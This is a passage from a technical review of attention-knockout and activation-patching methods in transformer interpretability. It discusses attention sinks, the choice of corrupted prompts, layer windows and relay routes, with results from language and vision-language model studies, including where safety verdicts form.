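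Some of the harm from zeroing attention weights appears to come from the lost weight itself and not from the lost content. In nine open language models, Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the $N$ largest attention weights at every position in every head and zeroed the rest. On web texts of 1,024 tokens, the smallest $N$ that kept average loss within 5% of normal was 16 for Llama-3-8B and 226 for Gemma-7B. When they scaled the surviving weights back up to sum to one, the smallest $N$ could fall substantially, by an amount that depended on the model and the allowed increase in loss.

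This experiment cut most of a model's edges at once, so it exaggerates the problem for someone cutting a single edge. If the source has a weight of 0.01, masking makes the other weights grow by only about 1%. But zeroing removes $0.01\,v_j$, while masking removes about $0.01\,(v_j - z)$, and these can still differ a lot if the values share a large common part.

For a single edge with a modest attention weight, masking seems a better default than zeroing, mainly because it doesn't depend on how the values are centered. Running both takes one extra forward pass, and if their scores have opposite signs, that indicates the result depends on where masking redistributes the weight. The choice matters most when the source position receives nearly all of a head's attention, which is common.

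### Attention sinks

In many heads, one position, called an attention sink, receives a large share of the attention almost regardless of what the text is about. In language models it is usually the first token, which is "When" in the example. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average in over 90% of heads in several language models.

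A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. The usual explanation for sinks is that such a head learns to put its weights on a position whose value is close to zero, so that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls this the no-op theory. Sinks shrink or disappear in models whose heads have a gate for reducing their own output, which the survey counts as evidence for the theory. How training makes the values at sinks so small is still unclear.

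Masking a sink of this kind makes the head active on a text where it would normally have added almost nothing. Suppose "When" holds 0.95 of the weight. Masking it multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a source that had a weight of 0.02 now has 0.40. The head then adds a full-sized average of the other positions it can attend to. This may change the model's answer a great deal and give the connection from "When" a high score even though it carried nothing, whereas zeroing the same edge changes almost nothing.

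*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small model trained for the purpose. Its single head had to leave some positions unchanged and alter others, and the input began with a spare token that had no assigned role. Positions that needed no change put 99.3% of their attention on the spare token, compared with 1.2% for the rest. After multiplication by the output matrix, the spare token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

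They also trained a two-layer model on a task that required a sink with content. The model had to find one particular token in a sequence of random vectors and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to put more than 90% of their attention on that token. The table gives the mean squared error of each model after the two cuts.

| Intervention | Empty sink | Sink with content, cut in layer 1 | Sink with content, cut in layer 2 |
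|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zeroing the sink's value | 0.019 | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Masking the sink | 0.144 | 0.59 | 2.27 |

Zeroing gave the right answer for the empty sink, but masking made the error nearly eight times larger. Both cuts detected the sink with content, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A model that returned its input unchanged would have an error of about 1. Zeroing produced an error several times larger than that, so it must have disrupted more than the delivery of the copied token.

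Fesser and colleagues found both types of sink in large vision models. In DINOv2, which Meta trained on images, empty sinks appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, and sinks with substantial values appeared mainly in the deeper ones. Removing those values changed the model's final vectors considerably. Replacing them with the sink value from a different image changed the vectors much less, so those sinks supplied largely the same content for every image.

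A sink can therefore supply something the model depends on without carrying information about the input. Zheng and colleagues give an example in π0.5, a transformer that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its sink is a marker at the start of the input. They measured how much different edits to the marker changed the robot's planned actions, and how often the robot then completed household tasks in a simulator.

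| Edit to the marker | Median change in planned actions | Tasks completed, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Masked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value taken from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

The last row shows that the marker's value carried almost nothing specific to the situation. Setting it to zero still changed the actions more than six times as much as masking did, because it removed a constant that the rest of the model normally received. Zeroing alone would suggest a strong and harmful connection, since the robot did better without it. The gain was smaller in a second run, from 114 tasks to 129, and halving the value gave 128. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the improvement. The gain from masking was small enough to be chance.

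Masking changed the output of the attention layers 1.9 times as much as zeroing did but affected the actions much less, so the size of the immediate change did not predict these results. The 1.9 figure excludes positions where the marker held more than 99.99% of a head's attention, because masking would have multiplied the other weights there by over 10,000. About half the positions in one layer were excluded for this reason.

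The marker's value was also short, with a length of 0.73 in the same layer, compared with typical lengths of 12.5 for image positions and 6.2 for text. But the marker received 78% of the attention, and a short vector with a large weight can contribute as much as a long vector with a small weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model. Setting the value of the sink, the first token, to zero in layers 2 to 30 changed the direction of the output of heads that add little. Their outputs had been unrelated or opposed to the main direction of the text's values, and after the change they lined up with it. A short value at a sink is therefore not proof that the sink is inactive.

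It helps to check both the attention weight and the length of $A_j v_j$ before cutting an edge. If the weight is large but the product is negligible, the source is probably an empty sink, and a high masking score for it is weak evidence about the task. If the product is substantial, replacing the value with one from another text can show whether the value is constant or depends on the input. When the source is a group of positions, the simplest precaution is to leave the first token out of the group and test it separately. Cropping can't avoid the problem, because every prefix includes the first token.

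## Replacing what the connection carries with content from another prompt

Zeroing and masking remove what the destination reads from the source position, while patching replaces it with what that position would have held if the text had been slightly different. The original text is called the clean prompt, and the altered text that supplies the replacement is called the corrupted prompt. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a book to". After the patch, END reads "Alice" at position 2, while every other position still reads "Mary" there.

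### Patching one connection step by step

To patch the connection from "Mary" to END in GPT-2 small:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the key and value at position 2 in all 144 heads.
2. Start a forward pass on the clean prompt. In each head, score position 2 with END's own query and the stored key, and score the other positions as usual.
3. Apply the softmax to these scores. Then average the values with the new weights, using the stored value for position 2.
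4. Write the result into the head's output at END, and leave the outputs at the other 13 positions alone.
5. Let the rest of the model run normally, record the new logit difference, and subtract it from the clean one.

With $k'_j$ and $v'_j$ for the stored key and value, the scores and weights are

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k'_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad s'_{it} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}} \;\text{ for } t \ne j, \qquad A'_{it} = \frac{\exp(s'_{it})}{\sum_{u \le i} \exp(s'_{iu})}$$

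and the head's weighted average of values becomes

$$z'_i = A'_{ij}\, v'_j + \sum_{t \le i,\; t \ne j} A'_{it}\, v_t, \qquad z'_k = z_k \;\text{ for } k \ne i$$

Step 4 limits the measurement to one connection. If the experimenter replaced the key and value for every reader, the score would include every route from position 2 in those layers.

The patched weights still sum to one, and the patched key and value are ones the model produces on an ordinary sentence. Patching therefore avoids the shrunken outputs that zeroing can cause and the inflated weights that masking can cause. It also handles the empty sink at "When". That word comes before the two prompts first differ, so its keys and values are the same in both, and patching it changes nothing.

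The procedure is related to path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used to work out how GPT-2 small does indirect-object identification. Path patching changes what one head sends to the queries, keys or values of chosen later heads, and freezes all the other heads at their original outputs. A connection patch is coarser, since it covers all heads between two positions at once and lets the later layers respond to the change.

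### Where the destination looks and what it receives

The corrupted key changes how much weight END gives to the source, and the corrupted value changes what END receives for that weight. The change in a head's output splits in the same way. For a single destination, with $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ as the weighted average of the other positions' values:

$$z' - z = \underbrace{(A'_j - A_j)(v_j - \mu_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{A_j\,(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{(A'_j - A_j)(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{both}}$$

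Masking and zeroing are special cases of this replacement. In masking, the new key makes the attention weight zero, and in zeroing, the new value is zero.

The head from before has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 5 and 2. Suppose its exponentiated scores are 6, 3 and 1, and that in the corrupted prompt the second source has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 3.

| Taken from the corrupted prompt | Weight on the second source | Output | Change |
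|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.300 | 2.300 | |
| Value only | 0.300 | 1.700 | −0.600 |
| Key only | 0.125 | 1.625 | −0.675 |
| Key and value | 0.125 | 1.375 | −0.925 |

The separate changes add up to −1.275, which is 0.35 more than the joint change. That 0.35 is an interaction effect.

Freezing the attention weights at their clean values leaves only the value term. The score then measures the effect of sending different content to END without changing END's attention weights. This holds only within the patched heads, because END's attention in later layers can still change.

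In a stricter version, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*) replaced the whole vector at one position in one layer, then froze every attention weight from there to the end of the model. Across more than 18,000 such patches in six small language models, 90% of the summed effect remained, so most of it came through values rather than changes in attention.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model that has read "Anna Oslo" completes a later "Anna" with "Oslo". At the later "Anna", the model has to find "Oslo" by the word that precedes it. An early layer makes this possible by carrying the first "Anna" into the position of "Oslo", where it becomes part of the key.

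Cheng and colleagues disrupted that early step, then restored one vector at a time in the attention layer that follows. In Qwen3.5-4B, restoring only the key at "Oslo" recovered 98% of the lost margin between the right answer and a wrong one. Across their seven model settings, this figure ranged from 83% to about 100%, and restoring the value or the query recovered much less. If a corrupted prompt replaced "Anna" and kept "Oslo", a patch with frozen attention weights would miss nearly all of this connection.

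The two routes can also matter at different points in the same task. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. The corrupted prompt had a different image and asked about a different shape. They built each pair of prompts so that every kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter.

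When eight heads at the word "star" read the image keys from the corrupted prompt, which had a different image, the model gave the letter in its own image from the panel where the other image had the star in 83.1% of cases. Patching the image values there instead, in 16 heads that include most of those eight, left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. But when 32 heads at the colon just before the answer read the other image's values, the model gave that image's letter in 93.7% of cases.

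The values at "star" could still carry information even though replacing them had no effect. Gandikota and colleagues think they carry the location of each panel, which is the same in both images, so replacing them wouldn't change the answer.

In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys; in Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set. Overwriting a stored key would have changed all four, so Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the attention scores for one head at a time. Handling heads separately makes no difference in an experiment that patches every head.

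Some models separate the two routes by design. The two-layer transformer in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) adds position information to queries and keys but not to values. Position can therefore influence which tokens its heads attend to, but it never enters the residual stream.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. If a two-token name replaces "Mary", every later token moves by one position, so the second "John" is at position 11 instead of 10. Its stored key then encodes the wrong position. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a shift changes the attention score directly.

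Differences in token count can rule out the most natural change to a prompt. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used text problems in which someone turns by various angles and the model has to work out what they then see. The experiments changed the direction of the last turn rather than an angle, the more obvious choice, because different angles can take different numbers of tokens.

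The two prompts should also have different correct answers. If the correct answer to both is "Mary", a patch that carries over all the relevant information may not change the logit difference.

The choice of what to change in the prompt determines what the score measures. Heimersheim and Nanda list ways to alter a similar sentence and the property each one tests. The table adapts their list to the running example, using single-token names.

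| Corrupted prompt | What changes | Right answer | First source that can have a nonzero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When **Alice** and John … John gave | the name of the indirect object | Alice | position 2 |
| When Mary and John … **Mary** gave | which name occurs twice | John | position 10 |
| When **John** and **Mary** … **Mary** gave | the names, but not their roles by position | John | position 2 |
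| When Mary and John … **Alice** gave | whether any name occurs twice | none | position 10 |

In the second row, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John", but patching the connection from position 2 to END gives a score of exactly zero because the prompts are identical up to position 9. With the first row's prompt, the same connection could well have one of the highest scores in the sentence. Someone who ran only the second row's test might therefore conclude that the connection from "Mary" to END doesn't matter.

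A patching score therefore reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching finds the information that distinguishes the two politicians, but not the information that leads the model to name a country, since both prompts call for one. A knockout would remove both kinds of information.

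They suggest using narrow changes to explore, because these show what each part of the model tracks, and broad changes to confirm a finished explanation. An early test of connection patching on the Mary and John sentence used a broad change, replacing all three names.

Adding random noise to the vectors of the key words requires no second sentence, but Zhang and Nanda advise against it after comparing it with swapping in a similar word. In their experiments on facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped word. On the names task, noise also made one head appear harmful, although that head normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred before. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly, and it largely stopped detecting repeated names. They call their evidence tentative, but a swapped word at least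 leaves a sentence of a kind the model can handle.

The corrupted prompt also supplies a yardstick. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, changing the whole prompt moves it by 6. A patch that lowers it by 2 accounts for a third of the total effect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

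This share can exceed 100%. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb of a movie review and got about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole review. A patched pass mixes two texts, and the combination may be abnormal even though each piece is normal. Patching every position of a layer gives exactly 100%, because all input to the later layers then comes from the other prompt, but the shares of separate connections need not add up to 100%.

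Experimenters can also patch in the other direction, putting clean content into a forward pass on the corrupted prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did. This tests whether the clean content is enough to restore the answer, whereas patching corrupted content into the clean prompt tests whether the clean content was needed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests aren't symmetric. If an answer needs two connections together, corrupting either one harms the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

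### What one connection carries in an arithmetic model

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied patching to a task in which an exact formula gives every intermediate quantity. They trained small transformers from scratch to read a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to output the digit of $N$ at that position when written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

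Positions count from the right, starting at 0. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so its base-16 digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the answer at position 2 is 00. The numbers range from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. The prompt spells out $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order, then a marker, and the model writes a two-digit answer after it. Three 10-layer networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training.

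One way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. The token that holds $D$ would be a good place for the first three steps, since it comes after $N$ and $B$ and can attend to both.

Darade and Thorat looked for these quantities with linear probes, which are ordinary regressions on a position's vector. At the token for $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly after the first layer and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96 after the third, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of only 0.50 for the quotient. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model computes the quotient at this token and then sends it to the output.

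Probes could already recover much of this from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones, which was a warning sign. To find out what the output positions took from the token for $D$, Darade and Thorat first masked the connection in more and more layers, once starting from the first layer (layer 0) and once from the last (layer 9).

| Cut from the front | Accuracy | Cut from the back | Accuracy |
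|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 99.83% | Layers 4–9 | 99.75% |
| Layers 0–1 | 73.08% | Layers 2–9 | 91.04% |
| Layers 0–2 | 55.85% | Layers 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All layers | 32.06% | All layers | 32.06% |

Results from either direction alone can be misleading. With layers 2 to 9 cut, accuracy was still 91%, so the first two layers were nearly enough by themselves. Cutting layer 1 as well brought accuracy close to the level with no connection at all. Cutting only layers 0 and 1 still left 73% of answers right, which on its own could make the early layers look only moderately important.

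Layer 1 reads the state of the $D$ token after layer 0, while the quotient was easiest to recover after layer 2. This weakly suggests that the model computes the output without first finishing the quotient. The evidence is weak because the quotient was already fairly easy to recover earlier, and because cutting a connection removes everything it carries, so a cut can't separate the effect of $D$ from that of a quotient that depends on $D$.

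Patching can separate them. Darade and Thorat replaced the key and value that the output positions read at the token for $D$ with those from another prompt, which they call a donor. They left the token's own vector unchanged. For each prompt the model answered correctly, they picked three donors with different correct answers, one differing only in $N$, one only in $B$ and one only in $D$.

| Donor differs in | Layers patched | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
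|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | all | 100.00% | 0% |
| $B$ | all | 100.00% | 0% |
| $D$ | all | 0.00% | 99.84% |
| $D$ | layer 1 only | 25.11% | 67.63% |

A donor with a different $N$ has a different quotient at this token. If the output positions relied on that quotient, at least some answers should have changed, but none did. When the donor had a different $D$, nearly all the answers changed to the donor's answer. The connection carries information about which digit to report, even though the token at its source also holds quantities that depend on $N$ and $B$.

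The last row uses a slightly different set of prompts, and its average covers results that varied widely across the three networks. Patching layer 1 gave the donor's answer in 81%, 79% and 43% of cases. Results for the full patch did not vary this much, and a smaller network with five layers showed the same pattern.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone. Accuracy was 93.4% with about a fifth of the candidate connections left, counting each layer's connections separately. $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reached the output by separate routes, and the model combined them there.

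The networks may still compute the quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze. Their result describes what one connection supplies while the output can also read $N$ and $B$ elsewhere. Without those other routes, the output might use the quotient at the token for $D$. Models that read images have this kind of fallback.

### What a model uses and what it can do without

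Earlier studies used knockouts to trace how information from an image reaches the last position, but their results conflicted. One found that the information goes there directly, and another that it always passes through the words of the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argue that knockouts can't resolve this conflict. A knockout measures how much worse a model does without a connection, but this doesn't establish whether the model normally uses that connection, because another route can take over.

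They therefore relied mainly on patching between prompts with the same question but different images. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B three tasks: naming an object (recognition), describing where one object is relative to another (relations), and saying where an object is in the image (localization). In the main test, they replaced the vectors of all the question's words, in every layer, with those from a forward pass on the other image. The question positions and image positions then carried information about different images, so the answer showed which positions the last position relied on.

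The table compares this with knockouts, for photographs and other natural images.

| Task | Change in accuracy, image to last position cut | Change in accuracy, image to question cut | Answers that followed the patched question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | +1.4 points | −2.7 points | 3.3% |
| Relations | −1.5 points | −34.9 points | 91.4% |
| Localization | +3.6 points | −18.3 points | 89.9% |

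Judging by the first column alone, no task needs the direct connection from the image to the last position. But patching showed that in recognition, the model named objects from the image positions, even though it did no worse when the last position could not attend to them directly. When the question and the image disagreed, 96.7% of answers followed the image. Patching the question's words one layer at a time also did not raise the probability of the other object at any layer.

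In a further experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and patched in the question's vectors from a pass on the real image. The model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of natural cases and in all the cases made from simple shapes. The question's vectors therefore also contain the object's identity, but the model uses this information only when the direct connection to the image is gone.

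This is strong evidence that a low knockout score doesn't prove a connection is idle. It is weaker evidence for a purely direct route, because Salazar and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt out of both the patching and the cutting, and some image information could have traveled through those tokens. They also patched the vectors of whole groups of positions rather than single attention edges. Replacing the question's vectors in every layer comes close to patching everything the last position receives from the question, but the special tokens also receive information from the replaced vectors.

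The main route also varied with the prompt. When the question listed the possible answers, recognition shifted toward the route through the question's words. Localization used the direct route for simple shapes and the route through the question for natural images.

Salazar and colleagues measured how far a patch moved the answer by applying the share formula above to the probability of the other image's answer and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. This limit hides whether a patch pushed the answer the wrong way or overshot. Using probability also caused a problem in the noise experiment on localizing shapes, where the score was only 0.08 even though the correct direction always ranked first among the four options. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's top answer was "center", which took most of the probability but was not one of the options.

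### The difficulty of building pairs

The patching experiments above mostly use short, regular prompts, in large part because they need pairs of prompts. Gandikota and colleagues wanted to know how a model plans a description of a picture. They used strips of shapes and letters because it is hard to control which objects the model mentions, and in what order, in an open description. They also dropped five letters that the model tended to misread.

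Making pairs from natural data excludes many examples. Salazar and colleagues made pairs for relations and localization by flipping an image horizontally. This swaps left and right, so it works only for questions whose answer is "left" or "right". They also kept only pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. After this filtering, 959 of 1,846 natural questions about relations remained, and 1,770 of 3,407 about localization. Findings from these pairs may not carry over to "above" and "below", or to images that are difficult for the model.

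Corrupted prompts are even harder to write for long texts. To change one variable name in a page of code, the experimenter has to change it everywhere it occurs, and if the new name is one token longer, each replacement shifts everything after it. In an essay, it may not even be clear what counts as a minimal change to one paragraph, or which later sentences would stop making sense. Computation is less of a problem. Scoring all 91 pairs of positions in the "Mary" sentence takes only one more forward pass than a knockout does, because a single pass on the corrupted prompt supplies every key and value.

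## Choosing layers and tracing routes through intermediate positions

Blocking attention from END to "Mary" in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small gives a single score. Blocking it in only some layers can show in which layers END takes information from "Mary", but the information can still reach END through the unblocked layers. It can also take many indirect routes through other positions, so a small score may only mean that the experimenter left another route open.

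### Which layers to block

Experimenters block a connection in one layer at a time, in a window of layers that slides through the model, in a run of layers that grows from either end, or in every layer. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers.

| Layers blocked | Extra forward passes | What a large effect shows | What a small effect can mean, even if the source matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $L$ | The answer depends on what the destination reads in that layer | A nearby layer delivers the same information |
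| Sliding window | About $L$ | The answer depends on something the destination reads in that window | A layer outside the window delivers it |
| First layer to layer $\ell$ | $L$ | Reading after layer $\ell$ is not enough | Later reading is enough |
| Layer $\ell$ to the last | $L$ | Reading before layer $\ell$ is not enough | Earlier reading is enough |
| All layers | 1 | The direct connection matters in some layer | A relay delivers the information |

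Cutting attention in a single layer often has little effect, because a source's vector usually changes only gradually from layer to layer, so END can often read in layer 9 what it missed in layer 8. Cutting a window of adjacent layers blocks these alternatives but makes the result less precise. Suppose END has to read "Mary" in layer 8 and nowhere else. A window of five layers blocks layer 8 whenever its center is between 6 and 10, so the graph shows a dip five layers wide even though only one layer matters.

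Windows can also miss a connection. If END can read "Mary" in either layer 3 or layer 11, and one reading is enough, no window of five layers blocks both, so the graph stays flat even though blocking all layers would have a large effect.

Gandikota and colleagues found a case like this when Qwen3-VL-8B listed the letters inside several matching shapes. Continuing the list correctly depends on which letter the model wrote last. When they blocked attention from the comma to that letter, the model repeated the letter 67.8% of the time. Blocking only layers 0 to 24 left 96.9% of answers intact, and so did blocking only layers 20 to 35. Attention in either the first 20 layers or the last 11 was therefore enough to carry the necessary information to the comma.

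Sweeps from the two ends can also make the same connection look very different, as they did in the networks that computed digits in other bases. A sweep from layer $\ell$ to the last layer helps show when a model makes a decision. Gandikota and colleagues used one to find when the model picks the next item in its list. Starting at layer $\ell$, they blocked all the text after the image from attending to the panel that should come next, and counted how often the model skipped to the matching panel after it.

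| Panel hidden from | Model skipped to the following match |
|---|---|
| First layer on | 84.8% |
| Layer 20 on | 72.2% |
| Layer 21 on | 37.4% |
| Layer 25 on | 2.8% |

They conclude that the model makes its choice in layers 20 to 25. The outcome is stronger evidence for this than a fall in accuracy would be, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that wrong letter so often.

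The most thorough option is to block every run of consecutive layers. That takes $L(L+1)/2$ forward passes, which is 78 for a 12-layer model and 1,176 for a 48-layer model.

### When a model reads the parts of a factual query

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in an experiment that used sliding windows, and several of the studies below copied their design. Each query, such as "Beats Music is owned by", contained a subject ("Beats Music") and words expressing a relation ("is owned by"). They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,209 queries and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, on 1,199. Each model had answered all of its queries correctly.

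For each layer, they masked the last position's attention to the subject, to the other words, or to itself across a window of layers around it. The window was 9 layers wide in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later. This order did not depend on whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

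The late reading makes sense because, by the upper layers, the subject position holds much more information than the name. Geva and colleagues looked up which vocabulary tokens best matched the vector at the last subject token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" by layer 40. When they removed what ten consecutive early MLPs added at that position, the share of such related words fell by about 88%.

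Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The two stages appeared in the same order, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect. Testing only single layers in that model would therefore have missed the first stage. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers.

Wider windows gave larger falls. Part of this is probably a real gain in sensitivity, since a wider window leaves fewer alternative routes open. But blocking more edges also disrupts the model more, which is how Geva and colleagues explain the larger falls. The position of a curve's peak is therefore more reliable than its height, which is hard to compare between window sizes.

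The 60% figure also includes an effect of the first token. Blocking the last position from attending to the first token hurt the prediction whatever that token was, as expected of an attention sink. When the first token was left unblocked, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained, so the order of the stages doesn't depend on whether the first token is blocked.

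Another test kept the direct edge from only one subject token open. GPT-2 XL usually still predicted the answer when that was the last subject token, but keeping a different one typically reduced the answer's probability by 50 to 100%. In a subject split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", only "nea" can attend to all the others. The direct edges from the first three tokens were unnecessary for the prediction because "nea" had already collected their information.

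### How information gets around a cut

The "Mary" sentence has eleven possible relay positions, and there are 66 ways to choose a layer in which a relay attends to the name and a later layer in which END attends to the relay. That makes 726 routes that pass through exactly one relay, even ignoring separate heads. Most of them probably carry no useful information, but blocking the direct edges leaves them all open.

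Geva and colleagues say they block a range of layers because of this leakage. Widening the range helps only partly, since intermediate positions may already have received information from the source in earlier layers. A large drop after blocking still shows that the direct edges mattered.

The direct effect of a source is its effect through the edges that run straight to the destination, and the total effect is its effect through all routes together. Separating them takes several cuts:

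| Cut | Pairs of positions blocked in the example | Routes from "Mary" to END still open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: END from "Mary" | 1 | Through relays |
| First leg: relays from "Mary" | 11 | Direct |
| Second leg: END from relays | 11 | Direct |
| Total: every later position from "Mary" | 12 | None |

These counts assume that the experimenter blocks attention in all layers. In a causal model, the total cut then prevents every later position from attending to "Mary", so no information about the name can reach END.

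Blocking the first leg is usually the better test of relaying. Blocking the second leg also stops END from reading everything else the relays hold, such as the word "gave" and both mentions of "John". A large fall would show that END depends on those positions, but not that it depends on them for information about "Mary". One solution is to compare two prompts that differ only at the source and measure how much of the difference between their outputs remains after blocking.

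### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues compared a direct cut with a total cut in 2022, a year before attention knockout was named. They took sentences from Wikipedia and hid a verb, as in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT was correct if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". The source was the noun that determines the verb's form, here "boy", and the destination was the blank.

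They zeroed attention weights in all 12 heads of each layer, for every run of consecutive layers. They did this once to prevent only the blank from attending to the noun, and again to prevent every token from attending to it, including the noun itself.

| Cut | Largest fall in accuracy | Layers that were enough for about the largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Blank from the noun | About 10% | 6 to 10 |
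| Every token from the noun | About 40% | 2 to 8 |

Blocking a single layer had almost no effect with either cut. The difference between the two rows suggests that much of the information travels through other words. BERT has no causal mask, so words on both sides of the noun and the blank can relay it. The total cut also worked in earlier layers, which is expected if information moves from the noun to other words first and reaches the blank later.

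Another experiment in the same study supports this timing. Lasri and colleagues erased the noun's number from its vector by removing every direction that a simple classifier could use to tell singular from plural. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy by 27 to 32% in layers up to 5, but by 4% at layer 8. The equivalent erasure at the blank had no effect at layer 8 and lowered accuracy by 29% at layer 10. At layer 8, then, accuracy depended little on the number at either position alone. Relays may have held the number, or the noun and the blank may both have had a copy.

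Lasri and colleagues conclude that the model passes most of the information indirectly. Their two cuts don't quite establish this, because they never blocked the relays while leaving the direct edge open. If accuracy had stayed high under that cut, the direct edge would have been enough on its own, and its score of 10% would only mean that the relays could replace it.

### Safety verdicts in models that read images

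In a more recent study, *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) cut attention on both legs of the route through an intermediate position. They asked models whether a request was safe given an image, with "Yes" meaning safe and "No" meaning unsafe. They built pairs of inputs that differ in one small detail but have opposite correct answers. In the text pairs, one word changes. For example, with a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, standing "behind" the railing is safe but standing "beyond" it isn't. In the image pairs, one region changes, such as a traffic light that turns red.

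The outcome was the gap between the two inputs in the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". With $z_s$ and $z_u$ for the safe and unsafe inputs, and a tilde for values after the cut, the share of the gap that survives is

$$\frac{\tilde{z}_s - \tilde{z}_u}{z_s - z_u}$$

The source was the changed word in text pairs and all the image positions in image pairs. The relays were the text positions between the source and the final token. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used only pairs that the model judged correctly. Each window covered about an eighth of the layers. The ranges below are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

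| Connection blocked | Gap kept, text pairs | Gap kept, image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final token from the source | At least 92% | At least 92% |
| Every later position from the source | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final token from the relays | 18–51% | 32–73% |
| Final token from the source and the relays | 12–20% | – |

The result in the first row holds for every window and also when the direct edges are cut in all layers, so the final token hardly depends on them. The other rows give results for windows in the layers where those cuts had the most effect.

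The layers where blocking did the most harm also fit a relay. For the source, these were windows of layers that ended at or before the layer where the final token starts to carry the verdict, and for the relays, they were windows that included that layer. The same layer was also identified independently by patching. In text pairs, it was layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 19 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. Replacing the final token's vector had almost no effect before that layer and restored nearly the whole verdict from there on.

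In text pairs, the total cut left more of the gap than blocking the relays alone. This is probably because the words after the source attend to it over many layers, so a single window misses much of that attention, while the final token picks up the verdict within a few layers.

Blocking the relays also cuts the final token off from the rest of the request, so the gap could shrink partly because the final token lacks information about what is being judged. The total cut avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the request readable. Combined with the weak direct effect, the total cut is better evidence for a relay than blocking the relays.

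Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested the first leg by strengthening it. In 59 image pairs, the models labeled the unsafe image safe even though they correctly answered a factual question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. The text positions after the image held little information about the hazard. The researchers estimated which image positions would push those text positions most toward "unsafe", multiplied the attention to the top tenth of them by 32, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This corrected 32 of the 59 verdicts, compared with at most 18 for the other methods they tried. The same boost in later layers corrected only one, presumably because the final token had already received information from the text positions by then.

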